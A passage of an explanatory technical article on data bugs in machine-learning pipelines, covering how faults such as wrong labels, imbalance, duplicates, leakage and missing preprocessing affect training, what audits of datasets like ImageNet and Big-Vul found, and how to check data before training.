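# Data bugs in machine-learning pipelines: what they do to training and how to detect them

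## What a data bug is and what a training run records

A data bug is a fault in a machine-learning model's training data, or in the steps that collect, label or transform those data, that gives the model something other than what its builders intended. These steps, together with the training and later use of the model, form a pipeline. Faults in ordinary program code often stop the program, but a data bug usually lets the pipeline keep running and produce a model that is worse than it should be.

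*Importance of Feature Scaling*, an example in the documentation of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses a table of wines from three classes, with one chemical measurement per column. Values for proline, an amino acid, run up to about 1,000, while those for hue stay between 1 and 10. The correct pipeline first rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then reduces the columns to two numbers per wine by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and fits a classifier to those numbers.

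Without the rescaling, proline has the largest numbers and therefore most of the variation, so its weight in the first component is about two orders of magnitude above that of any other column. The classifier then receives little information beyond the proline value. No step raises an error, but the model classifies only 35.19% of test wines correctly, which is roughly what guessing among three classes would give. With the rescaling, it classifies 96.30% correctly.

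Very little in the faulty run points to the missing line. The script automatically searches for the best strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small), and the search works as designed. It selects a value of 0.0004, compared with 20.69 in the correct pipeline, where a lower value means a heavier penalty. Someone who saw only the faulty run would have a properly tuned model and might well conclude that these wines are hard to tell apart. The 35% looks like a bug only when compared with the correct pipeline's 96%.

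### The expected output

Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, give a formal definition. A pipeline turns raw data into processed data, and it contains a data bug when at least one of its steps, here called $s$, satisfies

$$s(X_{\text{raw}}) \neq X_{\text{expected}}.$$

In words, the step turns the raw data into something other than $X_{\text{expected}}$, the output the whole pipeline would produce if everything in it worked. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because the first of three steps would count as a data bug even if it were correct, since it doesn't produce the final output. The definition also leaves out forgotten steps, although the same paper counts missing steps as data bugs. The paper's examples fit a reading in which every step that should be in the pipeline has an expected output, and a data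 bug is a departure from that output.

The hard part is knowing $X_{\text{expected}}$. Leaving out the rescaling is a bug in the wine pipeline because all the measurements help to separate the classes. If the small-valued columns were mostly noise, rescaling could make the model worse by giving that noise more influence, according to scikit-learn. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction for a model trained on pictures of sedans. If pickup trucks start to arrive, the world has changed, whereas solid black images mean that something upstream is broken. Both sets of images differ from the training data, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what should have arrived. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports the same obstacle for library code, where faults that raise no error have no universal test of correctness because the right result depends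 on the function, the input and the context of the call.

Researchers avoid this problem by using both a faulty and a clean version of the data. Shah and colleagues train one model on faulty data and another on a cleaned copy, then compare the results. A practitioner normally has only one dataset and has to write down some of what they expect of it instead, such as that pixel values lie between 0 and 255 or that no patient has two birth dates.

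Papers also differ on where to draw the line between data bugs and program bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) limits "data faults" to problems such as missing values, wrong labels, outliers and duplicates, and classes faulty preprocessing code as a program fault, along with badly configured layers. The broader usage of Shah and colleagues seems more useful for detection, because a wrong scaling routine and a wrongly scaled file both reach the model through its input.

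### The vocabulary of training

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs are close to correct. In a neural network, these numbers are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one unit to the next, and biases, which shift the result up or down. Developers split their examples into three sets. They use training data to adjust the model, validation data to compare versions and decide when to stop training, and test data to make a final estimate of the model's performance. According to the scikit-learn user guide, test data should never be used to make choices about the model.

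The loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the targets, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. For classifiers, it is commonly the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over three classes has a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The faulty wine pipeline has a loss of 0.957 on the test data, and the correct one has a loss of 0.0825. Undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability assigned to the right class, which is about 38% for the faulty pipeline and 92% for the correct one.

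The gradient tells, for each weight and bias, how the loss would change if that number moved slightly. A training step computes the gradient $g$ on a batch, meaning a small group of examples, and moves each weight $w$ a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (The procedure that applies the update is the optimiser, and most optimisers use a more elaborate rule than this one.) Bad data enter the model by this route. A wrong label produces a gradient that pulls the weights towards the wrong answer, and nothing in the formula discounts it. One example can be enough to do damage: Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018), a checklist from a university research group, warns that if normalisation gives a single image enormous or undefined pixel values, the gradient can explode and leave the whole model worse.

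An epoch is one pass through all the training data. Training converges when further steps no longer lower the loss appreciably, which can happen even on bad data. A model overfits when it learns the particulars of its training examples, including their errors, so that it keeps improving on those examples while getting worse on others. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from which training can restart. Checkpoints are mainly for recovering from crashes, but they also let an engineer rerun the same stretch of training.

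### What a run records and what a healthy one looks like

A typical log holds the training loss, the validation loss at intervals, the learning rate and the gradient norm $\lVert g \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, which is the overall size of the update signal at one step. Studies of data bugs record more. Shah and colleagues also logged the gradients, weights and biases themselves. *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues* (2026) sets out a plan along the same lines for models that predict which parts of a program are defective:

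- training error, validation error and the gap between them
- the size of the gradient in the first, middle and last layers, and the ratio of first to last
- the shape of the gradient's distribution, including the share of values near zero
- summaries of selected weights and biases

The plan measures each gradient after it is computed and before the optimiser uses it, then averages the measurements over the epoch. To compare whole runs, it uses only the final 20% of epochs, so that one odd epoch does not distort the result. This summary therefore misses any disturbance that appears early and then fades.

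In a healthy run of a classifier with $K$ balanced classes, the loss starts near $\ln K$, about 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten, because an untrained model should give each class roughly equal probability. The loss drops quickly, then more slowly, then levels off, with some jitter because every batch is different. The validation loss follows a similar path and, according to ApXML's training course, is almost always slightly above the training loss. Dropout, which switches off random units during training only, can push the training loss above the validation loss even when there is no bug. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting. The gradient norm is often erratic in the first steps and then settles, and no layer's gradients should stay at zero or be far larger than those of all the other layers.

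Normal-looking training and validation curves are fairly weak evidence that the data are correct, though. Validation data normally pass through the same pipeline as training data, so the two curves can agree perfectly when both datasets have the same fault. A fault introduced after training does not appear in the training log at all. In another scikit-learn example, the training data are scaled but the test data are not. The model is fitted correctly, but its mean squared error on the test data is 62.80 instead of 0.90.

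Sometimes the only sign of a data bug lies outside the usual measures. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user whose code resized images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of the intended 224, which gave each image about 21 times as many pixels. Loss and accuracy kept changing, and the visible symptom was that each step took longer. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay recalls fine-tuning runs in which the loss kept falling and the gradient norm looked perfect until the quality of the generated text collapsed. The only hint was a drift in attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over its input, which nobody was monitoring. This is one practitioner's recollection, but it fits the other cases.

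### One curve, several causes

An abnormal training curve is not enough to identify its cause. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a training log from a programmers' forum in which the loss falls only from 0.6898 after the first epoch to 0.6877 after the tenth, while validation accuracy stays at 57.16%. A loss of about 0.69, or $\ln 2$, is what a model gets by giving two classes equal probability. Scrambled labels could have produced the same log, but in this case changing the optimiser fixed the problem.

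Practical guides link the same loss pattern to both the data and the learning rate. For an oscillating loss, Google's machine-learning course recommends removing bad examples and lowering the learning rate. Lightly's *Model Instability Debugging*, a training tool's manual, lists the data and a learning rate that is too low as possible causes of a loss that stays high.

Errors in the training code can look like data bugs and be just as hard to notice. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe an optimiser bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, that applied gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's size) on only one of the GPUs that held copies of certain layers. The copies drifted apart for 10 days while loss and accuracy looked normal. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that made a model look up the wrong internal representations for some of its input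 words when the work was split across GPUs. The loss took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to drift 3% from that of a correct run. The later layers received almost the same input as they would from corrupted text, although every file on disk was fine.

Hardware is another source. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on defective GPUs at ByteDance that occasionally compute wrong values without any error signal. Engineers call this "silent data corruption", even though the training data are intact. In one incident, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The first two runs had loss spikes, the next two did not, and later runs spiked again at different steps. If the data order is fixed, a bad batch would recur at the same step in every run, and so would most code errors. An engineer can tell those two apart by swapping the batch and keeping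 the code. Comparing runs is less conclusive in practice, because training is not exactly repeatable unless someone has made it so.

Unlike a data bug, poisoning is deliberate. Somebody plants bad examples to change what the model does. A hundred flipped labels have the same effect on the loss whether an annotator flipped them by mistake or an attacker flipped them on purpose. But an attacker can choose examples that don't change the usual measures, so checks that catch accidents may miss an attack.

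These causes also occur together. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes late-night debugging of the data loader, loss spikes and a subtle bug in splitting the model across GPUs, all while building language models at one company. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 training errors that raised no alarm and traced 32% to the user's own code, 32% to the training framework, 12% to mathematical operations, 12% to hardware and 8% to compilers. The user-code group includes faulty data processing, which has no separate figure. Testing the model by itself will not find most of these errors. When *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that checks a model before training, was compared against 18 errors from the same collection, 15 were outside its scope, in places such as the training loop, the data loader and the distributed system.

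### The 2019 count

Nobody seems to have a good measure of how common data bugs are. Shah and colleagues state that they make up 26% of all bugs in deep-learning systems, more than any other kind. The number comes from Islam and colleagues, who read 2,716 well-rated Stack Overflow posts that contained code and concerned five deep-learning libraries. They found 415 bugs in those posts and another 555 in 500 GitHub code changes with "fix" in the title. The 26% is the share among only the Stack Overflow bugs. The share in the code changes is about 10% when each library's figure is weighted by its number of bugs, compared with about 19% for mismatched data passing between a model's layers. Islam and colleagues judged the two sources similar because a statistical test found no significant difference, but with only five libraries on each side, the test was unlikely to detect one.

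Their "data bug" is badly formatted or poorly cleaned input, which they say the compiler usually flags, unlike the silent fault in the wine pipeline. Their worked example stops with a type error, and more than 66% of bugs across all categories crashed the program. Between 2015 and 2018, data bugs fell from 30% to 10% of the bugs for TensorFlow and from 27% to 15% for Keras. They suggest that better data-handling libraries may be the reason. The figure is best read as a record of what programmers asked for help with in those years.

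People post on forums about code that visibly fails, but seldom about mislabelled examples, which they may never have noticed and which a stranger could not fix. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), by Humbatova and colleagues, gives some idea of how many data faults go unreported, because it combined forum posts and code changes with interviews of 20 developers. Wrong labels came up once in the posts and code changes and 12 times in the interviews. Too little training data never came up in the posts and code changes but came up 14 times in the interviews. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95% had run into faults in training data, more than for any other category. Of those who answered the question on effort, 78% said such faults took high effort to find and fix.

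## Kinds of data bug, by fault and by type of data

To find a data bug, it helps to know at which stage of the pipeline it entered and what type of data it affects. Collection gathers the raw examples, and labelling attaches a target to each. Transformation turns them into the numbers a model takes in. Splitting divides them into training, validation and test data. Ordering and batching settles which examples the model receives together, and when. Typical faults at the first four stages are:

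| Type of data | Collection | Labelling | Transformation | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | One function gathered from many versions | Harmless function marked vulnerable | Parser that misreads some constructs | Copies of a function in training and test data |
| Text | Reports too old for present use | Duplicate report marked as new | Mishandled special characters | Near-identical reports in both sets |
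| Numeric tables | Missing values, mixed units | Defective module recorded as clean | Columns scaled to different ranges | Scaling factors computed with test data |
| Images | Solid black frames | Wrong class, or an object with no label | Wrong pixel encoding | Near-identical scans in both sets |
| Language-model corpora | Repeated or garbled text | No separate step | Wrong division into tokens | Test questions in the training text |
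| Tasks with stored answers | Question with no clear answer | Wrong stored answer | Answer in a format the scoring program can't read | Test tasks among the training tasks |

Language-model corpora are the large bodies of text from which chatbots and similar models learn. The target for each word is the next word, so a garbled sentence is both a bad input and a bad target. Tasks with stored answers include an answer or test that a program uses to score the model. One example is BIRD, a set of database questions whose stored queries researchers later corrected.

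### Data faults in the Humbatova taxonomy

The *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* sorts 375 reported faults into 92 types. Humbatova and colleagues read 1,059 forum posts, issues and code changes, but only 149 of these described a relevant fault. The other 226 faults came from their 20 interviews.

The taxonomy has five main branches: the model's structure, its inputs, training, the use of GPUs, and calls to the software library. Most data faults fall under training rather than in a branch of their own. There, "training data quality" covers wrong labels, unbalanced classes and too little data, and "preprocessing of training data" covers missing and wrong steps. Faulty splits come under validation and testing, and wrongly formatted data come under inputs. One interviewee described data loaded with the channels first instead of last, and the code still ran without an error.

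In the follow-up survey of 21 developers, 61% of those who had encountered faults in training data called them critical, while 56% of those who had encountered preprocessing faults called them minor. These percentages are rough because the sample is small.

None of the 92 types concerns the order of examples. Humbatova and colleagues noticed this when they compared their list with faults that other researchers inject on purpose, because shuffling the data was the only injected training-data fault without a counterpart. Such faults are easy to construct all the same. Each batch should have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set,

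$$P(y \mid \text{batch}) \approx P(y),$$

but if a file of 10,000 images is sorted by class and nobody shuffles it, nearly every batch of 100 contains a single class. It is unclear whether developers seldom make this mistake or seldom notice it.

### Wrong labels

Label noise means that some targets are wrong. In the simplest model, each true label $y_i$ has the same chance $\eta$ of turning into something else:

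$$\tilde{y}_i = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{with probability } 1-\eta \\ \text{another class} & \text{with probability } \eta \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise rate, not the learning rate, which usually has the same letter. If half of 1,000 functions are vulnerable to attack and $\eta = 0.1$, about 100 labels are wrong, roughly 50 in each class.

Class-dependent noise has a separate rate for each kind of mistake, $\eta_{jk} = P(\tilde{y}=k \mid y=j)$. Suppose the labelling process marks 20% of the safe functions as vulnerable but never marks a vulnerable function as safe. Again about 100 labels are wrong, but now about 600 functions are labelled vulnerable instead of 500, and the errors all push the model towards predicting "vulnerable".

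Real noise tends to be lopsided in this way. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed a collection that researchers use to test document classifiers, made up of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

Labels can also contradict each other. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, audited four collections of C and C++ functions. In one, D2A, 47% of the entries had an exact copy with the opposite label. A model trained on D2A did not correctly identify any vulnerable functions until the researchers removed the contradictions.

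### Imbalance, overlap and drift

Class imbalance is a large ratio between the shares of two classes:

$$\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=l)} \geq \tau.$$

$\tau$ has no agreed value. Shah and colleagues give 10 as an example of severe imbalance, but for software data they count any ratio of 3 (a 75:25 split) or more as severe. In D2A only 1.44% of functions are labelled vulnerable, a ratio of about 68 to 1, so a model that labels every function safe is 98.6% accurate but finds no vulnerable functions.

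Dapaah and Grabowski (2025), in *When Data Quality Issues Collide*, use a score between 0 and 1 instead. They studied 374 datasets for predicting which parts of a program have defects. For two classes in the ratio $r$ to 1, their formula reduces to

$$1 - \frac{2}{r + 1/r},$$

which gives 0 for equal classes and 0.40 for a 75:25 split.

Class overlap means that examples of different classes have similar inputs. To measure it, Dapaah and Grabowski join all $n$ examples into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects every example. They then count the links between examples of different classes and divide by $n$. If 20 of the 99 links among 100 examples join different classes, the overlap is 0.20. The score doesn't show why the classes overlap. The table may lack a measurement that would separate them, or some labels may be wrong, since a mislabelled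 example usually sits among examples of the other class.

Concept drift is a change over time in how inputs relate to the right answer:

$$P_{t_1}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{t_2}(Y \mid X).$$

A function that protects passwords with the MD5 hash would have been considered safe in the early 1990s but is now considered vulnerable, although the code is the same. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. *Data Quality Antipatterns for Software Analytics* (Bhatia, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that is trained on golden retrievers and later applied to bulldogs, which are still dogs.

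People often confuse concept drift with a change in the inputs. Shah and colleagues treat out-of-date data as another name for concept drift, and cite a study in which tools for spotting duplicate bug reports did worse on reports from after January 2014. That drop fits concept drift, but it would also occur if programmers had started to write about different things. Telling the two apart requires labeling new examples that resemble the old ones and checking whether the labels have changed.

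### Duplicates and leakage

A duplicate is an example that has an exact or near copy elsewhere in the data. Croft and colleagues measure uniqueness as the share of entries with no such copy under the same label:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad u_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if entry } i \text{ has no copy} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Uniqueness was 0.899 for Devign and 0.830 for Big-Vul, both built from real security fixes, but only 0.021 for D2A. D2A's labels apply to individual lines, so a function with several flagged lines appears in the data several times. D2A also contains duplicates because two of its six source projects share most of their code.

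Duplicates turn into leakage when a split puts one copy in the training data and another in the test data. With a distance $d$ between examples and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the leaked share of a test set is

$$\frac{\left|\{x \in \text{test} : d(x, x') \leq \varepsilon \text{ for some } x' \in \text{train}\}\right|}{|\text{test}|}.$$

Croft and colleagues removed the shared copies and scored their model again with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score on D2A fell from 0.774 to 0.141, so most of the model's apparent skill came from memorizing functions in its training data. The score on Big-Vul barely changed, from 0.830 to 0.829, even though 17% of its entries have copies.

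In the tobacco documents, 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages. The rate for the validation set is almost the same. Larson and Leach conclude that the fault arose when the collection was assembled, not when it was split, so a new random split would not fix it.

Leakage can also come through the input itself. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on 92% of these pages, and a classifier given only features of the codes chose the correct category, out of 16, 69% of the time. A leading model's accuracy fell by 11 points without the codes. The codes do help predict a page's category within this archive, but they wouldn't help classify letters and invoices from elsewhere.

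### Missing and wrong preprocessing

Let $T$ be the transformation that a model's input should go through. If preprocessing is missing, the model receives $x$ instead of $T(x)$. If the preprocessing is wrong, the model receives $\hat{T}(x)$, where $\hat{T}$ differs from $T$ on at least some inputs.

Shah and colleagues define missing preprocessing as a mismatch in which a model is trained on preprocessed data $T(X)$ but receives raw data $X$ in use. In their experiments, however, they leave the preprocessing out of training as well. The two scikit-learn examples differ in the same way. The wine classifier was both trained and tested on data that had not been rescaled, whereas for the other model only the test data had not been rescaled.

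The faults differ by type of data:

- **Source code:** a lexer, which cuts a program into its basic symbols, fails on certain constructs, or a step that replaces names with placeholders replaces the wrong ones.
- **Text:** special characters and encodings go unhandled, or the special markers that one tool inserts mean nothing to the next. In one case, a grammar parser gave certain words the wrong tags.
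- **Numeric tables:** one column runs from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 1, or nobody removes columns that repeat each other. Bhatia and colleagues add postcodes stored as quantities, and centimetres mixed with inches.

Whether leaving out a preprocessing step is a fault depends on the model. For text, Shah and colleagues left out stemming (cutting words down to their roots), the removal of common words, and conversion to lower case. One of their two text models builds on BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary unstemmed sentences, so leaving out stemming may not be a fault for that model.

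The choice of text-extraction program affects a model's accuracy on scanned documents even when nothing is plainly broken. The tobacco pages come as images, and each research group chooses its own program to extract the text. Larson and Leach found that switching programs changed a model's accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive versions of a well-known document model differed by less than one point.

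Missing preprocessing steps outnumber wrong ones by 33 to 17 in the Humbatova taxonomy. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found more wrong steps than missing ones in five collections of reproducible bugs. Wrong preprocessing accounted for 69 of 547 individual faults, second only to badly chosen activation functions (the formulas that shape each unit's output). One programmer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting this raised a digit classifier's accuracy from 10% to 95%. These collections are unreliable for counting, though, because only 15.4% of the 305 bugs matched their original source in code, fix and training data and also used realistic data.

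### Error rates in real datasets

The usual reference on label errors, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021), estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten common test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and people checked them, so the estimate excludes errors that the algorithm missed.

Some later audits checked every example. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses two human relabelings of the validation images in ImageNet, the standard image-classification dataset. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated street scenes and everyday photographs, where each label consists of a box around an object and the object's class.

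| Dataset | Faulty labels | What the audit covered | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (code) | 20% | 70 functions labelled vulnerable | Croft and colleagues |
| Big-Vul (code) | 45.7% | 70 functions labelled vulnerable | Croft and colleagues |
| D2A (code) | 71.4% | 70 functions labelled vulnerable | Croft and colleagues |
| Juliet (artificial code) | 0% | 70 functions labelled vulnerable | Croft and colleagues |
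| RVL-CDIP (scanned pages) | 10.5% | All 400,000 pages | Larson and Leach |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 11.1% or 15.7% | 50,000 validation images, relabelled twice | Guo |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.8% | Test images, about 50 human votes each | Guo |
| COCO (objects in photographs) | 44.1% missing, 0.7% wrong class | 5,000 validation images, relative to original boxes | Penquitt and colleagues |

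In the code datasets Big-Vul, Devign and D2A, Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable. They found that 54% of these labels were correct in Big-Vul and 80% in Devign, but Shah and colleagues report the figures as if they covered all samples. Functions labelled vulnerable make up 5.78% of Big-Vul, so the errors found there amount to about 2.6% of the whole dataset. The same calculation gives about 9% for Devign and 1% for D2A, which reverses the ranking of the three datasets by error rate.

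Each figure also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, because 70 functions is a small sample. Two authors read each security fix and judged whether the function was related to the reported weakness, counting doubtful cases as correct. Many errors arose because security fixes often also change harmless code, for example when a programmer tidies up in the same change. In D2A, an automatic search had wrongly labelled ordinary changes as security fixes, partly because their descriptions contained words like "memory".

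Nobody knows the error rate among functions labelled safe, since "safe" usually means only that no one has reported a problem. *VulValidate* (2026) gives some indication, finding that 2,707 of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable (10.49%) also appear with a non-vulnerable label. Not all of these conflicts are errors, because a function can be dangerous in one program and harmless in another that checks its inputs first. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces a newer collection of 503,332 functions and grades the reliability of its labels, but cautions that unknown vulnerabilities may remain among the safe examples.

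Part of the disagreement over ImageNet is about what counts as a correct label. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. About 30% of the images show several labelled objects, and Guo counts these as correct if the original label names one of them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) applies a narrower test to 625 of the 1,000 classes and finds that about 5% of images contain nothing that any ImageNet label describes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which describes one of the relabelings, reports that some classes also overlap in meaning and traces ImageNet's errors into test sets derived from it.

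Selecting images can concentrate the errors. Makers of difficult test sets often keep only the images that existing models get wrong, and a model also counts as wrong when the label is. If a share $\pi$ of all labels is wrong, a share $f$ of all images passes the selection, and a share $c$ of the wrongly labelled ones does, then the error rate among the selected images is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

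Guo found that 66 classifiers all failed on 3.8% of ImageNet images, and 61% of those images had wrong labels. By this calculation, all the classifiers failed on about a fifth of the mislabelled images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main label error everywhere in object detection, but this depends on counting every object, however small. Counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and have a clear class reduces missing boxes in COCO from 44.1% to 7.3% of the original number of boxes, and badly placed boxes are then more common, at 9.5%. Some of the objects counted as missing also lie in areas that the original annotators had marked as a group or chosen to ignore.

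For text, Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that 25–40% of reports in one common type of bug tracker have wrong labels. There is less evidence about errors in stored answers. In VQA v2, a set of questions about images, Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators gave it, but such an answer may still be right.

### Whether imbalance and drift are bugs

Researchers disagree about whether imbalance and drift are faults. Shah and colleagues study both as data bugs, and the Humbatova taxonomy includes unbalanced training data. Bhatia and colleagues prefer "antipatterns", a term programmers use for habits that often cause problems without being errors. Their list for tabular data has eight main types, including wrong labels and duplicates as well as imbalance, overlap and drift.

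They argue that such features are harmful only in some circumstances and that removing them has drawbacks. Deleting overlapping examples may clarify the boundary between two classes or remove information about where it lies. In their experiments on defect prediction, most antipatterns had a negligible or small effect on performance. Only class overlap and columns with extreme values had medium or large effects, and only on some measures.

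Class imbalance can harm a model as much as wrong labels do, but harm is a poor test of whether the data is wrong. Most working code is not vulnerable, so an accurate sample of it is unbalanced. About 46% of the functions in Devign are vulnerable (48% in the version counted in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, 2025), because its makers looked for security fixes. That nearly even split is unrepresentative for a tool meant to scan ordinary programs.

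From here on, "data bug" is used in the narrower sense of a departure from what the pipeline's builders intended. Class imbalance is a bug when a pipeline step creates it by mistake, for instance when a filter drops most of one class. Imbalance that already exists in the world is a risk to manage. Drift is also a change in the world, but a pipeline has a bug if it keeps supplying data from 2014 when its builders meant it to supply current data. Experiments that create imbalance on purpose are still useful under this definition, because the model's response depends on the class shares and not on what caused them.

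### Faults that occur together

Most studies examine one fault at a time, but real datasets usually have several. Dapaah and Grabowski measured five conditions in their 374 datasets. Besides imbalance and overlap, they scored irrelevant columns, outliers and attribute noise:

- **Irrelevant columns:** $1 - MI(x,y)$, where the mutual information $MI$ measures how much a column $x$ tells about the label $y$.
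- **Outliers:** the share of values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of a column) below or above that middle half.
- **Attribute noise:** $\left(\sum H(x) - \sum MI(x,y)\right) / \sum MI(x,y)$, where the entropy $H$ measures how much a column varies. They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Imbalance and overlap occurred together in 368 datasets. Even attribute noise, the rarest condition, appeared alongside others in more than 93%.

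These counts probably overstate the problem, because they seem to include any score above zero, and hardly any real table scores exactly zero. The measures also depend on one another, since imbalance alone makes columns look irrelevant. A column can't carry more information about the label than the label itself contains, and a very unbalanced label contains little. If 2% of modules are defective, even a column that predicts defects perfectly has an irrelevance score of about 0.86 (with information in bits).

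The severity of the conditions is better evidence. Most models began to perform worse at an overlap of about 0.20, an imbalance score of 0.65–0.70 and an irrelevance score of 0.94. The imbalance threshold corresponds to a ratio of roughly 6 to 1, well beyond the 3 to 1 that Shah and colleagues call severe. The average dataset scored 0.21, 0.68 and 0.96 respectively, so it was at or past all three thresholds.

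Combinations like these can make a single fault look harmless or even useful. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, seemed to improve slightly at extreme imbalance. When Dapaah and Grabowski grouped the datasets by their other conditions, they traced the improvement to very unbalanced datasets with little attribute noise. They compared existing datasets without injecting faults, so their thresholds are correlations. They also used one train–test split per dataset and default model settings, and the thresholds may shift for a well-tuned model.

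Wrong labels and overlap also occur together in Bhatia and colleagues' data, where 94% of the rows with more than one antipattern involved these two. Larson and Leach corrected the labels, duplicates, codes and other defects in the tobacco documents at once and retrained 13 models. Every model became more accurate, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, although removing the codes alone had lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points.

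## Checking a dataset before training

Many data bugs can be found in minutes by inspecting the data, without a training run. It makes sense to check single values first and work up to the whole dataset, because errors in single values can hide problems such as duplicate rows. For example, an exact-match search for duplicates will miss two copies of a row if one gives the weight in grams and the other in kilograms.

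Take a made-up table from a delivery company that wants to predict, at the moment of posting, whether a parcel will arrive late.

| Row | Set | Weight (kg) | Distance (km) | Refund (€) | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 1.2 | 340 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Training | 4.5 | 820 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | Training | 2,300 | 95 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Training | 0.8 | 610 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | Training | 3.1 | 150 | 0 | No |
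| 6 | Training | 2.0 | 480 | 0 | No |
| 7 | Test | 0.8 | 610 | 9 | Yes |
| 8 | Test | 5.6 | 270 | 0 | No |

The weight in row 3 is in grams. Row 7 is a copy of row 4 on the other side of the split. The refund column leaks the answer, because the company pays refunds only after a parcel has arrived late. Different checks find these three faults:

| Check, in order | Finding |
|---|---|
| Types and missing values | Nothing |
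| Ranges (weight between 0 and 30 kg) | Row 3 |
| Constraint between columns (a refund implies a late parcel) | Nothing |
| Class counts | Nothing: three late, five on time |
| Duplicates | Rows 4 and 7 are identical |
| Overlap between sets | Row 4 is in training, row 7 in test |
| Predicting the label from one column | Refund alone gets all eight rows right |
| Inputs after preprocessing | Five of the six training weights are almost equal |

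### Types, ranges and missing values

Range limits work best on large errors. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Google's search engine in which a program that recorded the age of web documents switched from days to hours. A 30-day-old document was then recorded with an age of 720. An upper limit of ten years, or 3,650 days, would still pass that document and flag only those more than about 152 days old. The column's average is a better test because it rises 24-fold. A few distances recorded in miles in a column of kilometres would pass both tests.

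A count of missing values should include empty strings and stand-ins such as −1. Pipelines often fill gaps with a default value, which makes the column look complete, so it is best to count the gaps first. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that a badly chosen default can change a model's predictions.

For source code, the equivalent check is whether each entry is a whole function. Croft and colleagues found that 33,246 of the 188,636 functions in Big-Vul were incomplete. Nearly all of these were missing the beginning, because parsers commonly start at the line with the function's name and miss a return type on the line above. D2A had 10,824 entries with no code. Training only on complete functions didn't significantly improve results, though, so a failed check doesn't always mean a worse model.

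### Constraints between columns

Some values are valid on their own but not together. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that became Amazon's Deequ, using a video service's logs as an example. In those logs, every viewing must start before it ends. Similarly, in a product catalogue, an item in the T-shirt category must have a T-shirt size.

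When nobody knows such rules, Deequ can train a small classifier to predict one column from others and raise an alarm if its predictions get worse. On 845,000 fashion products, a classifier predicted the brand from the product name alone with an F1 score above 97% (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found). A sharp drop in that score on new data would suggest that one of the two columns had changed.

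Satisfying a constraint doesn't show that a column is safe to train on. In the parcel table, every refund belongs to a late parcel. This is a correct business rule, but it also means that the refund column leaks information about the label, which is whether the parcel was late.

### Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation

With both Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), an engineer declares what normal data look like and the software works out how to measure it. Tu and colleagues reduce most such declarations to one form:

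$$\theta_l \leq M(C) \leq \theta_u.$$

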